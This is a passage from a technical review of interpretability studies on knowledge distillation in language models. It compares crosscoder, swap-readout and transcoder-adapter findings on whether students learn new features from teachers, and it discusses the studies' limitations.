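| Features the teacher dominated | 0 | 42 | 30 |
| Features the distilled student dominated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frequently used features that changed by less than 20% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

The last row covers features that were active at least 100 times in the two students combined, over about 3 million tokens. Roughly 15,000 of the 32,768 features in each setting met this threshold. A feature counted as gained or lost if it was active at least 10 times in one student and never in the other. No feature met this criterion.

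A feature can be active equally often before and after distillation, but on different tokens. Of the features active on a token before or after distillation, an average of 12% were active at only one of those times with the JustRL teacher, and 8% with the other two teachers.

Distillation barely changed the student's share of the features that the 7B teachers dominated. The student accounted for 0.19 of these features' decoder norm both before and after distillation, and its share of any one feature changed by at most 0.015. But mathematics problems were unlikely to teach the student most of these features, which respond to things like film titles, religious texts, place names and the dates of web posts. A few concern mathematical notation.

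Counting dominated features can also miss a feature that the student learned from its teacher. If the starting student lacks a feature and the distilled student copies it completely, the shares of the decoder norm are 0 for the starting student and 0.5 each for the distilled student and the teacher. No model's share is above 0.5, so no model dominates the feature.

The swap readout could also miss a copied feature. Both readings include the teacher's activation, which may be enough to push the feature over the threshold even when the student lacks it. The feature would then seem active both before and after distillation. Yu and colleagues report that the two students' decoder directions nearly coincide, which is better evidence against copying because a copied feature would have a much longer direction in the distilled student.

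None of the three teachers provides an ideal test of whether features pass from teacher to student. The student learned a lot from the JustRL teacher, but that teacher dominated no features. The 7B teacher from the running example dominated 30 features, but the student barely improved. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B provides the best test because it dominated 42 features and the student improved by 7.8 percentage points, but most of those features probably had little to do with the training problems.

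#### Changes at words such as "Wait"

With the JustRL teacher, 6 of the 50 features that changed most were for words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "Wait", "So" and "maybe". That is 12% of the 50, compared with 0.4% of all features. These features also moved towards the teacher's frequency:

| Feature | Change in the student after distillation | Teacher compared with the starting student |
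|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | −35% | −34% |
| "So" and "Therefore" | −35% | −36% |
| "maybe" and "perhaps" | +42% | +52% |

Both students read the same text, so these numbers don't tell us how often the student writes "Wait" in its own answers.

The teacher's and student's output probabilities also diverged most at these words. With JustRL, the divergence at these words was 3.0 to 3.6 times its average. On-policy distillation reduces this divergence, so it makes sense that it changes features for these words.

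The pattern was weaker with the other teachers. Of the 50 most-changed features, 6 were for words like "Wait" with JustRL, compared with 2 with Skywork and none with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Even with JustRL, then, such words explain only a small part of the largest changes.

### A warm-up before distillation

Developers often fine-tune a student on some of its teacher's answers before on-policy distillation. Yu and colleagues tested whether this warm-up works because it adds features to the student. They used a different student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and a teacher made by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning. The warm-up used 704 correct answers written by the teacher.

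The student started with an average accuracy of 9.7%. On-policy distillation alone raised it to 17.6%, the warm-up alone to 18.9%, and both together to 22.0%. The teacher scored 36.3%.

A crosscoder comparing the student before and after the warm-up found no features specific to either version. The number of teacher-specific features also barely changed. In crosscoders trained on the teacher and student, 24 features had a relative norm above 0.8 for the teacher before the warm-up, and 25 did after it.

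The warm-up did change how often the student's features activated. Yu and colleagues compared these changes with those from on-policy distillation by calculating the logarithm of each feature's change in frequency under both kinds of training. The warm-up moved the student 46% as far as on-policy distillation did, measured along the direction of on-policy distillation's changes. A random change of the same size in the activations barely moved it in that direction (−3%).

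The warm-up also made changes that on-policy distillation didn't, mainly to features for the conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation. These changes largely remained after on-policy distillation.

#### Adding and removing the warm-up's changes

To test whether these changes caused the better accuracy, the researchers transferred them between students without changing any weights. At every token, they did the following:

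1. Run the student from before the warm-up, the student from after it and the teacher on the text so far.
2. Use the swap readout to get the feature activations of both students, and subtract one set from the other.
3. Turn this difference into a change in activations with the crosscoder's decoder for the student.
4. Add the change to the middle layer of the student that had only on-policy distillation, or subtract it from the student that had both kinds of training.
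5. Run the remaining layers and generate the next token.

As a control, they randomly reassigned the changes to other features before decoding them.

| Student | Unmodified | With the warm-up's change | With the shuffled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation only, change added | 18.6% | 21.3% | 15.9% |
| Warm-up and on-policy distillation, change subtracted | 21.9% | 19.2% | 23.4% |

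The study's strongest causal evidence is that adding the change produced most of the warm-up's benefit and subtracting it removed most of the benefit. The shuffled changes did neither, so the result depends on which features change.

These results are based on only 100 problems, with eight answers to each. The 95% interval is 0.5 to 6.0 percentage points for the gain and 0.4 to 5.3 for the loss. These intervals account for the choice of problems, but not for how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the students. Most of the gain came from one competition, AMC 2023, where accuracy rose from 37.8% to 45.6%.

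The intervention also requires running the warmed-up student alongside the modified one. It therefore transfers the results of the warmed-up student's computation at each token, so the modified student doesn't have to compute when each feature should be active. Adding the full difference between the two students' activations would show whether any of the benefit comes from differences that the crosscoder's dictionary doesn't capture.

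### Fine-tuning on another model's solutions

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about learning from a teacher's text. They trained two copies of each starting model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, and the other learned through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

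The fine-tuned copies had many features with a relative decoder norm above 0.8, and some close to 1. They also seemed to have lost features, since a noticeable number had relative norms near 0. The copies trained with reinforcement learning had few features at either extreme. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Fine-tuning also did more damage to other abilities than reinforcement learning did. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base raised its accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 26.0% to 68.4% but lowered its accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, from 78.5% to 51.8%. Reinforcement learning raised both, to 77.0% and 89.5%.

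However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's text. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. The crosscoders also used the L1 penalty, which can make shared features look specific to one model through shrinkage and decoupling. Both comparisons used this penalty, so it can't explain the difference alone, but these errors can occur more often when a model has changed more. The results are good evidence that fine-tuning changed the models more, but only weak evidence that it created new features.

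Shi and colleagues left the teacher out of their crosscoders, so we also don't know whether the apparently new features resemble its features.

They also report that the features most specific to the fine-tuned model appeared early in training and then changed little. They trained a separate crosscoder at each of five stages and compared the top 50 features, so the result depends on how well they could match features across the five dictionaries.

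In another experiment, they strengthened features in the starting model that reinforcement learning had made more active. With 16 such features strengthened, Qwen2.5-7B answered 55.6% of a set of SciQ questions correctly. This suggests that the model already had useful features that it wasn't using enough. But the set contained only questions the model had failed, so any change could only improve its score. Strengthening 16 random features would show how much of the gain depended on the choice of features.

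### Changes in computation

A student can learn a new computation without learning a new representation. For example, it may already represent that a calculation has ended and learn only to write "Wait" at that point. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the larger model in the running example.

Besides attention heads, each Transformer layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues trained a sparse network $T$, called a transcoder adapter, to reproduce what distillation changed in each MLP:

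$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{starting}}(x)+T(x)\approx\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{distilled}}(x).$$

One experiment combined the distilled model's attention with the MLPs of its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plus the adapters. The combined model wrote answers about as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the distilled model's gain in accuracy. Without the adapters, it showed little sign of the distilled model's reasoning, so the changes in the MLPs were essential.

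An AI model classified a sample of 7,000 of the roughly 229,000 adapter features. It labelled 48% as general language, 37% as technical subjects such as mathematics and code, and only 8.6% as reasoning behaviour. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may mostly increase knowledge of particular subjects. These percentages are a very rough measure because they don't account for how much each feature affects the answers.

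The researchers then traced the word "Wait" to 5,623 features of two kinds. Some directly promoted words such as "wait" and "hmm", and others were active on the formatting at the start of the conversation. Removing all of them reduced the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of answers. Accuracy fell on only one of four benchmarks, the 2025 AIME, where it went from 26% to 20%.

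In one example, the model wrote "Wait" after finding the correct answer, 70. Hu and colleagues found that the answer did not meaningfully contribute to the "Wait", and they found no adapter features for checking the answer or expressing doubt. Calling a feature that is active around "Wait" a "self-reflection" feature may therefore overstate what the model is doing.

The features that promoted "Wait" mostly responded to representations that the starting model already had. This supports the view that distillation teaches a student to use existing features in new ways. But the method can't rule out new representations, because an adapter feature shows only that the computation changed. The method also doesn't explain changes in attention.

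### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the student learned from | Starting point | Sparsity method | What the researchers measured | Features specific to the trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and Tegmark | DeepSeek-R1's text | Qwen2.5 models | L1 | Relative decoder norm | Some |
| Troitskii and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's text | A Llama base model | L1 | Relative decoder norm | Some |
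| Shi and colleagues | Qwen3-32B's solutions | Two Qwen base models and a Llama chat model | L1 | Relative decoder norm | Many |
| Yu and colleagues, on-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for the student's own text | A student already distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | BatchTopK | Decoder norm and swap readout | None |
| Yu and colleagues, warm-up | 704 of the teacher's answers | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | BatchTopK | Decoder norm and swap readout | None |
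| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1's text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | L1 | Changes in MLP computation | Not tested |

All the crosscoders that found specific features used L1, and all those that found none used BatchTopK. This difference could explain much of the disagreement, since when Minder and colleagues trained both types on the same models, the L1 crosscoder labelled far more features as specific.

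Yu and colleagues suggest that the source of the text explains the difference between their warm-up and the fine-tuning by Shi and colleagues. Their warm-up used answers from the same teacher that the student would later learn from, on the same mathematics problems, while Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. This is plausible, but the studies also differed in their sparsity methods and amount of training. The warm-up used 704 answers and trained only small matrices added to the weights, while Shi and colleagues used tens of thousands of problems and trained all the weights.

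The form of distillation probably matters too. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from text it generated itself, so training mostly adjusts the likelihood of outputs it could already produce. Training on a stronger model's solutions can instead expose the student to steps it would almost never generate. The studies don't establish this explanation, because none trained the same student both ways and compared the results with the same kind of crosscoder.

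### Does distillation only reweight features?

Yu and colleagues conclude that on-policy distillation mostly changes how a student uses features it already shares with its teacher, and doesn't add new ones. This is a reasonable description of what they observed, but the evidence is still too limited in several ways to apply the conclusion to distillation in general.

The analysis covered only one layer, the output of block 14, counting from 0. On a given text, this output depends only on blocks 0 to 14, so the 13 later blocks could have learned any number of new features without affecting the measurement. Ruling this out would require crosscoders at several later layers.

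The student in the main experiment had also been trained on DeepSeek-R1's text beforehand. If distillation created features for reasoning, it may have done so during that earlier training, and on-policy distillation may have only adjusted how the student used them. Baek and Tegmark's findings are compatible with this, since they compared distilled models with the same students before distillation. The warm-up experiment avoids the problem because Qwen3-1.7B-Base had not been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but that experiment involved very little fine-tuning.

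The crosscoder might also miss small new features. With the JustRL teacher, distillation changed the student's activations by about 12% of their length, or 1.4% of their squared length. The crosscoder left 18% of the student's variance unexplained, about 13 times that 1.4%, so it could miss the whole change and still reconstruct the student almost as well. BatchTopK's bias towards shared features makes this more likely. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes countering this bias in narrowly fine-tuned models by adding a loss for the difference between the models that only the non-shared part of the dictionary can reduce.

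A change can be ambiguous even when the crosscoder captures it. Suppose a student already has features for "multiplication" and "error", and distillation adds a feature for "error in a multiplication" whose direction lies halfway between them. A crosscoder without a separate entry for the new feature can represent it as the two old features being active together. The swap readout would then indicate reweighting, although the student had learned to detect something new.

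In a fairer test, researchers would train two copies of the same starting student to the same accuracy with the same teacher, using the teacher's text for one copy and on-policy distillation for the other. They could compare both copies with the starting student at several layers, using BatchTopK crosscoders, latent scaling and several random seeds. Because all three models have the same width, they could also use a difference autoencoder to look for small changes that the crosscoder missed.
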